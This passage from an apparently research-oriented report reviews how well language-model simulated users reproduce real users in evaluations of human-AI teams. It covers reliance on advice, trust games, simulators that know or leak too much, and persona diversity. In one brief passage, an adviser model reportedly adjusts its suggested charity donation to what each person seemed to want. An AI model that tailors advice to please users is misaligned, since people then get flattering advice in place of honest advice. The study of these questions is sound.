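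Huang had not planned the split by correctness in advance, and it depends on the judgment of a model from the same family as the simulator. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged 150 of the challenges instead, real users also pushed back about twice as often on wrong ones (27 per cent, against 14 per cent on right ones), though GPT-6 Luna's rates were still much higher (50 and 25 per cent). These figures are not rates of overreliance, because a user who notices a mistake may say nothing and ignore it.

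Huang also told GPT-6 Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. Pushback on wrong endorsements fell from 57 to 41 per cent, but pushback on wrong challenges barely changed, from 54 to 52 per cent. The instruction stopped the simulator from correcting some of its own claims, but not from disputing an assistant it could identify as wrong.

### Trust games, bets and donations

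There is also evidence that language models can imitate human trust. In the trust game, a standard economics experiment, one player receives ten dollars and decides how much to send to a partner. The partner receives triple that amount and decides how much to send back. Xie and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), had language models take the first player's role. According to *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), they gave the models 53 invented personas, and the models generally chose to trust their partner. GPT-4's behaviour was especially close to people's, which Xie and colleagues took as a sign that simulating human trust is feasible. A later study of the game, *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), found that how closely a model matched people depended heavily on its size and on how researchers asked for its decision,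 particularly when more money was at stake.

A model's success in this game is weak evidence that it relies on advice as people do. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) describes trust in the game as choosing to take a risk based on beliefs about what the other player will do. The player has to guess whether the partner will share, and there is no correct amount to send, whereas someone who receives advice has to judge whether it is true. A language model can often answer questions that the person it is simulating could not. It could therefore send the same sums as people in the trust game and still reject wrong advice that would have fooled them.

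Models' stated attitudes can also differ from their behavior. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models from mid-2024 to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms on 27 tasks. Every model rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. People in an earlier study had also tended to prefer experts.

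The researchers then showed the models ten predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, and asked them to bet 100 dollars on the better one. Each was the better predictor in half the trials, so a perfect judge would have bet on each equally often. When the predictions were about students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 70 per cent of the time. Previous experiments found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. The models were not playing human characters, so this is not a direct test of simulated users, but it suggests a simulator could pass a questionnaire about trust in AI and still behave unlike people when it has to choose.

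Maier, Wong and colleagues (November 2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour*, studied a decision with no correct answer. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI adviser as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, but the differences in average pledges were not statistically significant: £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with neither.

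When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how much it would give, it gave the full £97 in all 20 queries, whether they addressed it as a participant or as an adviser. But in conversations where it named a sum, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues think the model adapted to what each person seemed to want. An attitude measured by questioning a model directly may therefore not carry over to a conversation.

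The model served mainly as the adviser in this experiment, and Maier and colleagues did not try to make it imitate particular donors. A simulated donor with a detailed persona might have kept some of the money. But if a researcher had used the model without a persona as the donor, and it had given £97 in every group, the simulation would have shown no effect of advice, as the human study did, but only because the donor had nothing left to give. It would also have overstated the average donation by about £70.

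### Why the right average is not enough

A simulator can match people's average reliance and still be useless for testing a design meant to reduce overreliance. On the LSAT questions, people who saw plain advice accepted 66 per cent of the right advice and 56 per cent of the wrong advice. With the reminder to verify, the rates were 71 and 44 per cent. If exactly half of the advice were wrong, overall reliance would be 61 per cent without the reminder and 57.5 per cent with it. The reminder would then reduce overall reliance by only 3.5 points, even though it cut acceptance of wrong advice by 12.

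A simulated user that accepts 61 per cent of all advice at random would match people's overall reliance on plain advice. But it would accept right and wrong advice equally often, so it could never show that a reminder helps people tell them apart. Checking the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice separately would reveal this flaw. Even a simulator that matched both rates for plain advice, though, might not react to a reminder as people do.

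Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments*, tested this second problem using an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries either saw one of 11 messages about climate change or were in a control group. Three small language models, including GPT-4o mini, predicted each person's beliefs, support for climate policies and actions. Across countries, the models' accuracy in predicting people's responses was almost unrelated to their accuracy in predicting the messages' effects (a rank correlation of 0.10).

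The prompt that best reproduced the control group's responses even gave worse estimates of the climate messages' effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Climate messages are very different from AI advice, and stronger models might do better. But a developer who tunes a simulator to match ordinary conversations, and then uses it to test a new warning, also assumes that matching people's usual responses makes the simulator better at predicting how those responses will change, an assumption that failed here.

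Huang found a similar pattern in conversations with chatbots. Examples of real users' replies in similar situations brought GPT-6 Luna's overall rate of pushback closer to the human level. But it still pushed back equally often after challenges and endorsements, about 24 per cent of the time.

A simulated experiment can also go wrong because the simulated people change between conditions. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this user drift. In a real experiment, researchers assign people to conditions at random, so both groups contain the same mix of personalities. A language model with only a short persona fills in the missing details from whatever it reads, including the design under test. The acceptance rate in condition A is then

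P(accept | A) = Σₓ P(accept | A, x) × P(x | A)

where x is the type of user. In a real experiment, P(x | A) is the same in every condition. In a simulated one, it may not be.

Suppose cautious users accept 30 per cent of wrong advice and trusting users accept 70 per cent, and that a warning has no effect on either. Without the warning, the model plays each type half the time, so the acceptance rate is 50 per cent. The warning makes a cautious user seem more likely, so the model plays the cautious type in 75 per cent of conversations. The rate falls to 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 40 per cent. The warning appears to have reduced overreliance by 10 points, but the drop comes entirely from the model playing cautious users more often.

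To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about something the design could not have changed, such as their race or a belief they already held. If the answers differ between conditions, the simulated people are different too. One remedy is to add more characteristics to the persona and keep them the same in every condition. This reduced the bias when the characteristics were closely related to the design and the outcome, but less relevant ones did not reliably reduce it and sometimes increased it. For a test of reliance, the persona might specify how often the person checks facts and how well they know the subject.

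Simulated comparisons of designs can still match human results. Kirk and colleagues reported that in PRISM-X, GPT-4o ranked four versions of an assistant in the same order as the people it was simulating. But that study measured which version people preferred, and people may well prefer an assistant that makes them over-rely on it. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), by contrast, GPT-4o failed to reproduce people's biases and added its own, so the simulation and the human experiment led to different findings.

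Nobody seems to have published a test of the same reliance intervention on both people and simulated users. The LSAT experiment could supply the human results. Simulated users would answer the two questions, see one of the four versions of the advice and answer again. A good simulator should accept wrong advice less often when it sees the reminder, without rejecting right advice more often. The human results would be only a rough target because each group made around 100 decisions about wrong advice. The true effect of the reminder could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 25 points. A useful comparison would need more questions, more people and simulated users that do not already know the answers.

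## What goes wrong when the simulated user knows or can do too much?

A simulated user that can solve the task alone leaves the assistant little to contribute, and one that gives away hidden facts does part of the assistant's work. Both faults tend to raise scores and can make the evaluation rank assistants in the wrong order.

A simulated user's excess ability comes from the language model's training. A model that can do a sum will often do it even when playing someone who cannot. Information leaks usually come from the instructions. Researchers put the answer or the full specification in the prompt, and the simulated user reveals something that a real user would not know or would not volunteer. Taking the answer out of the prompt prevents that leak, but a capable model may still work the answer out.

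### How a capable simulator can reverse a ranking

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 60 easy and 40 hard. A person working alone solves 30 of the easy tasks and none of the hard ones. The model that simulates this person solves all 60 easy tasks alone. Assistant A explains basic steps well and helps the person solve another 24 easy tasks and 4 hard ones. Assistant B is stronger on difficult problems and helps the person solve another 6 easy tasks and 16 hard ones. With either assistant, the simulated user gains as many hard tasks as the person does, but no easy ones, because it already solves them all alone.

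| | Alone | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 30 | 30 + 24 + 4 = 58 | 30 + 6 + 16 = 52 |
| Simulated user | 60 | 60 + 0 + 4 = 64 | 60 + 0 + 16 = 76 |

The simulated user does better with B, although people do better with A. The simulated score is 6 points too high for A and 24 points too high for B, so subtracting a fixed amount from both would not restore the order. Subtracting the simulator's own score of 60 also fails, because it gives an uplift of 4 for A and 16 for B, while a person's uplift is 28 for A and 22 for B. Dropping the easy tasks would leave a fair comparison on the hard ones, where B really is better, but most of A's value to people comes from the easy tasks. The simulated results contain no information about how well A helps with those tasks, so no later adjustment can recover it.

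A simulated user that is too capable does not always change how the assistants rank. If A also helped more on the hard tasks, both people and the simulated user would rank it first. The ranking is most likely to be wrong when the assistants have different strengths and one of them is good at things the simulated user can already do easily, as an assistant for beginners might be.

### One script or two agents

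A single model that writes both sides of a conversation is an extreme case of knowing too much. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, had two language models of the time, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, act out 90 social situations with five pairs of characters each. They compared three arrangements:

- **Script:** one model saw both characters' private goals and wrote the whole conversation.
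- **Agents:** a separate model played each character and saw only that character's goal and information.
- **Mindreaders:** separate models played the characters, but each could also see the other's goal and secrets.

GPT-4 rated how well the characters achieved their goals, and scripted characters scored significantly higher than separate agents. When the task was to haggle over an item for sale, scripted characters reached a deal in 94 per cent of conversations and separate agents in 30 per cent. In another task, two strangers at a party each had a private list of friends and had to find out whether they had one in common. The mutual friend's name came up 13 per cent of the way through scripted conversations on average, compared with 39 per cent for separate agents. In one script, a character makes a few lines of small talk and then asks whether the other knows Jacob, who is the mutual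 friend.

The mindreaders did about as well as the script at finding the mutual friend, so seeing the other character's list was enough to match it. In haggling, they did significantly worse than the script, so knowing the other side's price cannot explain all of the scripted deals; a single author can also make both characters agree.

The experiment included no human conversations, so it does not show whether 30 or 94 per cent is closer to how often people would strike a deal. Human judges found the scripted dialogues more natural, probably in part because the separate agents were long-winded. Choosing a simulation method by how natural its dialogues sound would therefore have favoured scripting, despite its leak.

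Training a model on conversations written with too much knowledge can pass the problem on. Zhou, Su and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations and then had it play separate characters. Its deal rate rose to 93 per cent and it sounded as natural as the script, but it barely improved at finding mutual friends. It had learned to guess names early, which works only for a model that has seen both characters' lists of friends.

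In a team evaluation the assistant is a separate model, so no single model writes both sides of the conversation. But much the same problem arises when the simulated user's prompt contains the solution, because the simulated user then has information a real user might lack, and readers of a benchmark may be unable to tell. Zhou, Su and colleagues had to read the code of a 2023 simulation by Park and colleagues to find out how it worked. They propose that researchers publish a "simulation card" with their results, a short form describing how the simulation works. They also want studies to state how much each party could see.

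### Why a better assistant is not a better user

Excess ability would matter less if models could reliably pretend not to know things. In the role test by Naous and colleagues, the assistant asks the simulated user to answer the user's own question. GPT-4o mini refrained from answering twice as often as GPT-4o. The chat versions of two Llama models show the same pattern, with the 1-billion-parameter model refraining 78 per cent of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 63 per cent. The test counts any attempt to answer as a failure, even if the answer is wrong. Real people did not take the test, and some would surely have guessed too, so 100 per cent is not necessarily the right target.

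Naous and colleagues also measured how well each model predicts what real users write, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens in the users' messages, and P is the probability the model gave each token xᵢ, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 7 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. On conversations not used in its training, UserLM-8b scored 7.4. The 1-billion-parameter Llama assistant scored 20.8 and the 8-billion-parameter one 36.3, so the larger assistant was worse at predicting users.

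Naous and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the two roles. Developers train an assistant to be complete, correct and flexible, while a user has to be stubborn about what they want. In another test, the user asks who sang a song, and the assistant says it is unsure and suggests talking about unusual instruments instead. Playing the user, GPT-4o stuck to its question in 71 per cent of such cases and UserLM-8b in 95 per cent.

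The results of Naous and colleagues support the claim that better assistants are not necessarily better user simulators. Their abstract goes further and says that better assistants yield worse simulators, but the evidence for this is mixed. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o mini on three of their six measures of user behaviour and worse on the other three. The larger Llama model was also better than the smaller one at sticking to its question.

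GPT-4o scores lower as the assistant when UserLM-8b plays the user, but part of the drop may come from missing information. No assistant can solve a word problem without one of its numbers, and UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76 per cent of the facts in the task, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-4o in the same role.

Kantharuban and Mueller compared several simulators with real customers on τ²-bench and point out that a fluent simulated user can still abandon its goal. The assistant then fails a task that a real customer might have pursued to the end, so a lower score is not always more realistic.

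### Playing a weak student

Tutoring systems need simulated users who are bad at the task. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "competence paradox" for the difficulty of making a model with broad knowledge behave like someone with very little. It proposes writing down an "epistemic boundary" that lists the concepts and methods the student can use at a given moment, along with the student's misconceptions.

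Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulators with such a boundary. GPT models played three schoolchildren in conversations with real teachers. One of the children, Raphael, always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger. For 325 − 74, he works out 7 − 2 in the tens column and gets 351 instead of 251. When a teacher asked how many apples would be left after taking 30 from 325, the simulator gave the correct answer, 295, instead of the 315 that Raphael's method produces.

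Xu and colleagues call this knowledge leakage. They also found that the simulated child sometimes described the flaw in its own method, despite an instruction in its profile not to notice it. Together, the two kinds of leak made up about 79 per cent of the violations in Raphael's conversations, 66 per cent in a science task and 44 per cent in a first-grade addition task. The researchers selected only transcripts with at least one violation, so these figures show which errors are most common but not how often a typical conversation goes wrong.

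They then returned to moments where a leak had occurred in the subtraction and science tasks, and tested whether it would happen again. The model always had the child's profile, but saw different amounts of the earlier conversation. For GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original children, the share of replies that broke the profile was:

| What came before the teacher's question | Subtraction | Science |
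|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 62% | 22% |
| The original conversation, in the instructions | 90% | 47% |
| The original conversation, as separate messages | 88% | 37% |
| A new conversation with the model's own replies | 70% | 33% |

A developer who tested the simulator only with single questions would therefore have underestimated how often it leaks information in conversation. The rates are high partly because the test used only cases where this model had already failed.

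More capable models generally leaked less, which seems to contradict Naous and colleagues. The difference may be due to the instructions. A detailed profile gives the model written rules to follow, which stronger models do well, whereas Naous and colleagues' prompts described how users write rather than what they do not know. But more reasoning did not help, as GPT-5.5 broke the profile more often in conversation with high reasoning effort than without it.

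It is still easier for a model to stay within a profile than to reproduce a real student's mistakes. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, had models write the student's next message in real online mathematics lessons between middle-school students and human tutors. When the real student had made an error, GPT-4.1 made the same one in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases, even with a personality profile drawn from that conversation. GPT-5 mini, which reasoned before replying and was given the evaluation criteria, did so in less than 1 per cent. Small Llama models fine-tuned on real lessons reached 5 to 8 per cent. The best possible score is unknown and may be well below 100 per cent, because a real student might not repeat the error if the lesson were replayed.

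The prompted models did slightly better on a cruder measure, which checks only whether the simulator and the real student were both right or both wrong. They matched the student on 59 to 60 per cent of turns, compared with 56 to 58 per cent for the fine-tuned models. But this measure can favour simulators that are too capable, because a simulator that is nearly always right will match the student on nearly every turn that the student got right.

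*HACHIMI-II* (2026) tries to avoid the paradox by asking the model to predict, in the third person, what a particular learner will do next, instead of telling it to be a weak student. The model can then use what it knows to predict the learner's mistakes, rather than having to suppress that knowledge. On three sets of test data, the distribution of simulated students' accuracy was 2.4 to 8.4 times closer to that of real students than with the best alternative method. Closeness was measured by Wasserstein-1 distance, which is roughly the average amount each student's accuracy would have to shift for the two distributions to match. This result concerns answers to test questions, which are simpler to predict than a conversation with a tutor.

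### What error audits overlook

Researchers who check simulated users for errors mostly look for broken instructions. In τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues sorted the errors of their simulated customers as follows:

| Error | Airline (100 conversations) | Shop (50) | Telecoms (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rules for taking turns | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Left out a required instruction | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Invented or misstated details | 15 | 2 | 0 |
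| Ended the conversation too early | 2 | 3 | 8 |

None of these categories covers a customer who knows or reveals too much. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers on τ-bench tend to give every detail in their opening message, and a simulator that does this may be following its instructions perfectly. The most serious errors in the audit were omissions and early endings, which make the assistant fail. Fixing only those errors would raise scores without correcting the faults that already make them too high.

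In the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 played a customer who needs technical support, but it could fix about half of the problems itself if it also had the company's tools and manual. It solved 34 per cent of the tasks as the assistant, and about 18 points more when Barres and colleagues removed the customer and let it operate the phone as well. The benchmark limits what the customer can do by giving it only phone controls and readable status messages, and by having it act on the assistant's requests. But Barres and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model the gap between experts and novices. A model playing a retired librarian can therefore follow an instruction to reset the "APN settings" that might confuse a real one.

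When a simulated user breaks its instructions, it sometimes also leaks information. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), a simulated user based on the open model Qwen3 235B failed 137 of 500 workflows. Half of its errors were "goal drift", which includes skipping a step or switching to a fallback too early. For example, if a traveller will accept an aisle seat only when there is no window seat, a simulator that offers this compromise before the assistant has searched reveals something the traveller would have kept back. The paper's method, ReUST, cut the failures to 34 and goal drift by 85.5 per cent.

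### When the simulated user has seen the answer

Researchers sometimes show the answer to the simulated user on purpose. *Multi-Turn Agentic Scientific Literature Search via Workflow Induction* (2026) tests assistants that search for scientific papers. In each case, the assistant has to find between 6 and 15 target papers. Before searching, it can ask the user up to four or five questions, each with three to five possible answers. The simulated user is a large Qwen3.5 model that is given details of the target papers so that its answers fit what the search should find.

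The benchmark uses several checks to stop the simulated user from giving the papers away:

1. The prompt forbids it to mention titles, authors or other identifying details.
2. A program searches each reply for parts of the titles and authors' names.
3. A smaller language model looks for less direct hints.
4. If either check finds a leak, the simulated user has to write a new reply.
5. If it keeps leaking, the program substitutes a general statement of preference.

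These checks add model calls, and they can be too strict, because a real researcher may well name an author whose work they have in mind. The checks also cannot catch a leak through the choice of answer. If the assistant asks whether the user prefers work on images, text or sound, the simulator can look at the target papers and pick the right field every time without using a forbidden word. Five questions with five options each could in principle divide the literature into 5⁵ = 3,125 groups and identify the right one. Real users also narrow a search by answering questions, but they sometimes rule out papers they would have wanted because they have not seen those papers yet.

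GPT-5.4 with web search put at least one target paper in its top five in 72.5 per cent of cases when it asked no questions and 79.0 per cent when it did. Some of that gain could come from the simulated user's knowledge of the targets. Researchers could test this by giving the simulated user only a written description of the research need and measuring how much of the gain remains. A simulated user that knows the targets does not guarantee better results, though. A small Qwen3.5 model with a set of search tools fell from 69 to 58 per cent when it asked questions, as it made more errors building its searches.

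Six volunteers also tried three of the systems. They were satisfied with 74.7 per cent of the papers from PaperPilot, the paper's own assistant, and 32.0 per cent of those from GPT-5.4. In the simulated test, the trained version of PaperPilot had scored 77.0 per cent, slightly below GPT-5.4 with web search. The simulated result was a poor guide to these six people's preferences, but leaks may not have caused the difference, because the two tests used different tasks and measures.

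### What the remedies cost

Withholding the answer is safer than checking for leaks, but it leaves the simulated user with less to guide it. Naous and colleagues gave UserLM-8b only the general aim of each conversation, because a model given all the details tends to repeat them. But it then made up extra demands at a rate of 44 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-4o. A simulated user that invents demands is hard to use with a benchmark that accepts only one correct result.

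A program can instead keep the facts and release them one at a time. In τ²-bench, the simulated customer has a mock phone and does not learn that airplane mode is on until it checks the screen. This prevents early disclosure however capable the model is. But someone has to build the environment, which required 30 phone functions, and Barres and colleagues have not yet done the same for their shop and airline. If the program releases a fact only in reply to the right question, the simulated user never volunteers anything, which is also unrealistic.

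A weaker model playing the user has less ability that it needs to hide, and *CentaurBench* relies on this by using a weaker "worker" model. But results from Xu and colleagues suggest that weaker models are also more likely to lose track of the profile they are given. A developer who uses a weaker model to stop the simulated user from solving the task may therefore find that it forgets the task instead.

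Forcing the simulator to make errors seems more direct. *StudentSim* (2026) describes earlier work that builds controlled imperfect reasoning into simulated students, so that they make mistakes instead of correcting them. It also reports that teachers find simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language. Adding mistakes would not fix these problems. A larger difficulty is that an error has to last until the right kind of help arrives. In the example with 100 tasks, researchers could make the simulator fail 30 of the easy ones, so that it scores 30 alone, like the person. If it then drops its errors at the first hint from either assistant, as the simulated students of Do and colleagues often did, it will again score 64 with A and 76 with B.

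The easiest safeguard is to report a simulator-alone baseline. Researchers give the simulated user the same instructions as in the main test, ask it to complete the tasks without an assistant, and publish its score next to the human-alone score. In the example, a simulator score of 60 against a human score of 30 would be a clear warning. Comparing the scores task by task is better, because the simulator and humans can have the same average but succeed on different tasks. Both comparisons require human-alone results, which ChatBench has for its questions but many benchmarks lack.

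A simulated user that is forced to make errors can stop making them during a conversation, so a matching baseline does not prove that the simulator is safe to use. Researchers could add a second run with an assistant that contributes nothing and only replies "Are you sure?" or "Tell me more". If the simulated user solves many more tasks in that run than people would, the extra successes come from its own ability or from facts in its prompt, and an evaluation of a real assistant would wrongly credit them to the assistant.

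## Can persona descriptions reproduce the variety of real users?

Persona descriptions can reproduce only part of the variety of real users. Descriptions drawn from people's behaviour in real conversations make simulated users more varied, but they do not always bring the assistant's success rate closer to its rate with real people. Demographic descriptions, such as a person's age, country or religion, are less dependable, because language models may exaggerate, shrink or reverse the differences between groups.

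A human-AI team evaluation needs varied users because people differ in skill, language or dialect, how long they will keep trying, and what they want from an assistant. For example, one user wants an email sent, while another wants a draft to check first.

Suppose assistant A guides a bank's customers through a form one question at a time, and assistant B explains everything in one long message. A succeeds with 70 per cent of beginners and 60 per cent of experienced customers, while B succeeds with 45 per cent of beginners and 85 per cent of experienced customers. If half the customers are beginners, both assistants succeed 65 per cent of the time. A simulator that always plays the same middling customer could reproduce both averages and show no difference between the assistants. But a bank where 80 per cent of customers are beginners would do much better with A (68 per cent) than with B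 (53 per cent).

### Dialect, age and country

In *Lost in Simulation*, people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played the customer in 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks. GPT-4o was the assistant throughout, and it also played the simulated customer. The American participants described themselves as White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The study grouped participants by age and by dialect or country, and most groups had about 40 people, who each did four tasks.

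The table shows how often the assistant succeeded with each group, and the calibration error across six levels of task difficulty:

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
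| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point gap between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 or over, at 52.1 against 33.4 per cent, though only 22 AAVE speakers were that old. With AAVE speakers, the assistant took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version, in 39 per cent of tasks, against 25 per cent for the other group. The study cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of race or other differences between the groups.

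Differences between countries were not statistically significant. With about 160 conversations per group, a difference between two success rates would have to be roughly 11 points to reach significance, so smaller real differences could exist.

With simulated customers, the assistant succeeded in 50.0 per cent of runs on these tasks, within one percentage point of its rate with speakers of Standard American English and more than 10 points above its rate with AAVE speakers. The close match is partly luck, because the researchers had chosen the tasks so that the simulated rate would average 50 per cent. Still, a shop that compared the simulator's average only with results for Standard American English speakers would not have noticed that it overestimates success with AAVE speakers.

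Changing the model that played the customer changed the score nearly as much as dialect did. Across all 115 shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

### Why the calibration errors are probably too high

To sort the tasks by difficulty, the researchers ran each one five times with simulated customers and counted the successes. They picked three tasks at each level, from none out of five to five out of five, and used the same counts as the simulated success rates. Reusing the counts exaggerates the extremes, because a task with a true success rate of 20 per cent has a 0.8⁵ = 33 per cent chance of failing all five runs. If the researchers repeated the runs, some tasks in the bottom group would succeed and some in the top group would fail, an effect called regression to the mean.

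The size of the effect depends on how the tasks' true success rates are spread. If they were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, tasks with k successes in five runs would succeed in (k + 1)/7 of new runs on average, or 14 per cent for tasks with no successes and 86 per cent for tasks with five. Comparing the original counts with many new runs of the same simulator would then give a calibration error of 8.6 points, not far below the 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. The effect would be smaller if the assistant nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed the others.

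Some evidence suggests that the groups were unstable. When the researchers repeated the runs with a simulator told to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks changed groups. The new instruction probably caused some of these changes, but chance probably caused many of them, because the overall success rate fell only from 50.0 to 46.7 per cent.

Regression to the mean could account for almost half of the gap on the hardest tasks, where American participants succeeded in 30.8 per cent of attempts and simulated customers had never succeeded. It affects the results less on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent, where people succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time. Regression would lower the 60 only to about 57, so most of that gap is probably real. The difference between the dialect groups is unaffected, because the researchers compared both groups with the same simulated results. Using one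 set of runs to sort the tasks and another to measure success would have avoided the problem.

### Adding a name and a city

The same researchers tested whether a short persona would help by giving the simulated customer a typical first name and a large city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians. They sorted the tasks again after each set of runs, so much of this change could be noise. Although the Indian persona reduced the calibration error, it raised the assistant's success rate to 55.6 per cent, further from the 46.2 per cent with real Indian participants.

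Asking the model to be less polite reduced the error for AAVE speakers, Indians and Kenyans by 4 to 6 points and raised it slightly for the other two groups. These changes may also be noise, but the request was reasonable because simulated customers used polite phrases in 39 per cent of their messages, compared with 16 to 24 per cent for the human groups. The model's rate differed from every group's rate by more than the groups' rates differed from one another. Correcting the errors a simulator makes for every group may therefore matter more than telling it which group to imitate.

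### Simulated twins of real people

PRISM-X was a stricter test because each simulated user was modelled on one real participant, using that person's demographics and statements. Kirk and colleagues had collected the statements two years before the experiment, but 92 per cent of participants agreed that their statement about AI still reflected what they wanted.

The twins' combined rankings of the four versions of Llama came close to people's. But individual twins often chose a different favourite from their counterparts, both when they read the person's real conversations (judging) and when they held their own (conversing):

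| | Same favourite as the person |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Twin, conversing | 32.3% |
| Twin, judging | 40.1% |
| The person's own scores | 68.8% |

Giving the twin the person's real opening message and letting it continue from there produced much the same agreement as the conversing condition.

Some of the twins' failure comes from GPT-4o's preference for the first option it is shown. In the conversing condition, it ranked the first version in its list best 44.9 per cent of the time and the last version best 7.2 per cent of the time. People chose the first version 24.1 per cent of the time and the last 28.6 per cent. Since the order was random, GPT-4o's preference for the first position has nothing to do with the person in the profile.

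Although the twins were based on 530 different descriptions, they were also much more alike than the people. Kirk and colleagues measured how much any two users' messages differed in meaning, and the distances between twins hardly overlapped with the distances between people. The difference was largest in conversations about emotional wellbeing. Twins tended to discuss general topics such as remote work or a universal basic income. Only people brought up certain other topics, including abortion, immigration to the UK and news from after GPT-4o's training. Twins also repeated phrases from their profiles more often, scoring 3.6 out of 10 on this measure, compared with 1.4 for people.

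GPT-4o is now an old model and the prompt was simple, so a newer simulator might do better. But basing personas on records of past behaviour does not guarantee variety either. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* compared personas with about 268,000 Amazon reviewers and found that even personas built from real users' histories had a narrower range of preferences than the users did.

### Stereotyped groups and blurred groups

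The clearest evidence on demographic personas comes from surveys, which are simpler than working with an assistant. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographics of real respondents to an American survey and a survey of 63 countries. They then measured how much of the variation in answers depended on a person's group:

η² = variation between groups / total variation

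η² measures how much of the variation in answers is explained by people's group, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent in the models' answers. The models also made the gaps between groups two to four times too large, and in at least half of the cases they gave the strongest views to the wrong group.

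The demographics did not help the models predict individuals, either. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. The table was right for 58.9 per cent of the American answers, and the best model only equalled it. In the international survey, the table was right 38.8 per cent of the time, and the models were right 17 to 25 per cent of the time when they had to give a single answer. The more capable models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one. In a team test, the same exaggeration could make every older customer confused and every younger one fluent, so an assistant that gives simple explanations would look better for older people than it is.

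*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026), by contrast, found that language models understated differences between groups when given eight of a respondent's earlier answers and up to 15 demographic facts. In the typical model, these differences were only about a fifth of their real size. About one in nine of the differences that the models did show were in the wrong direction. For example, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government is not responsible for retirement income, but in seven of 11 models atheists were more likely to say so. The two studies used different models, questions and ways of asking, so it is unclear whether adding earlier answers made the models understate group differences instead of exaggerating them.

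Wang and colleagues also swapped demographic records between respondents but kept each person's earlier answers. In reality, people earning at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. After the swap, the simulated gap between these income groups was 51 points when respondents were grouped by their assigned income and 2 points when they were grouped by their real income. The models had mostly answered from the assigned demographics and ignored each person's earlier answers.

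A simulator can reproduce a known difference between groups without accurately representing any individual in them. Persona labels worked best for circumstances such as savings and debts, where the typical model reproduced 76 per cent of the differences between groups, compared with 22 per cent for attitudes. Patience and willingness to trust advice are probably closer to attitudes than to circumstances.

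Demographic personas can also be too consistent. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared personas from 28 models with respondents to an American survey and found that the personas' attitudes were more tightly linked to one another than real people's. If the same holds for behaviour, simulated experts may always be patient and precise as well as knowledgeable, in which case the evaluation would never test an assistant with an expert who is in a hurry.

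Writing a longer persona may not solve the problem. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites evidence that simulated opinions tend to move further from people's as a language model writes more of the persona. In the study by Wang and colleagues, an invented persona with nine details gave worse estimates of public opinion than no persona.

### Learning descriptions from conversations

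Kantharuban and Mueller offer an alternative to personas based on demographics. Their method, calibrated user embeddings (CUE), learns from differences between what real users and language models write. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, here a user's behaviour and style in one conversation. The method has four steps:

1. At selected points in a real conversation, four language models write what they would have said in the user's place.
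2. GPT-5.4 Mini compares these replies with the real ones, and compares the user with five other people. It writes up to 15 instructions about how people differ from the models, how this user differs from other people, and how the user writes. One instruction might be to answer the assistant's questions late or out of order.
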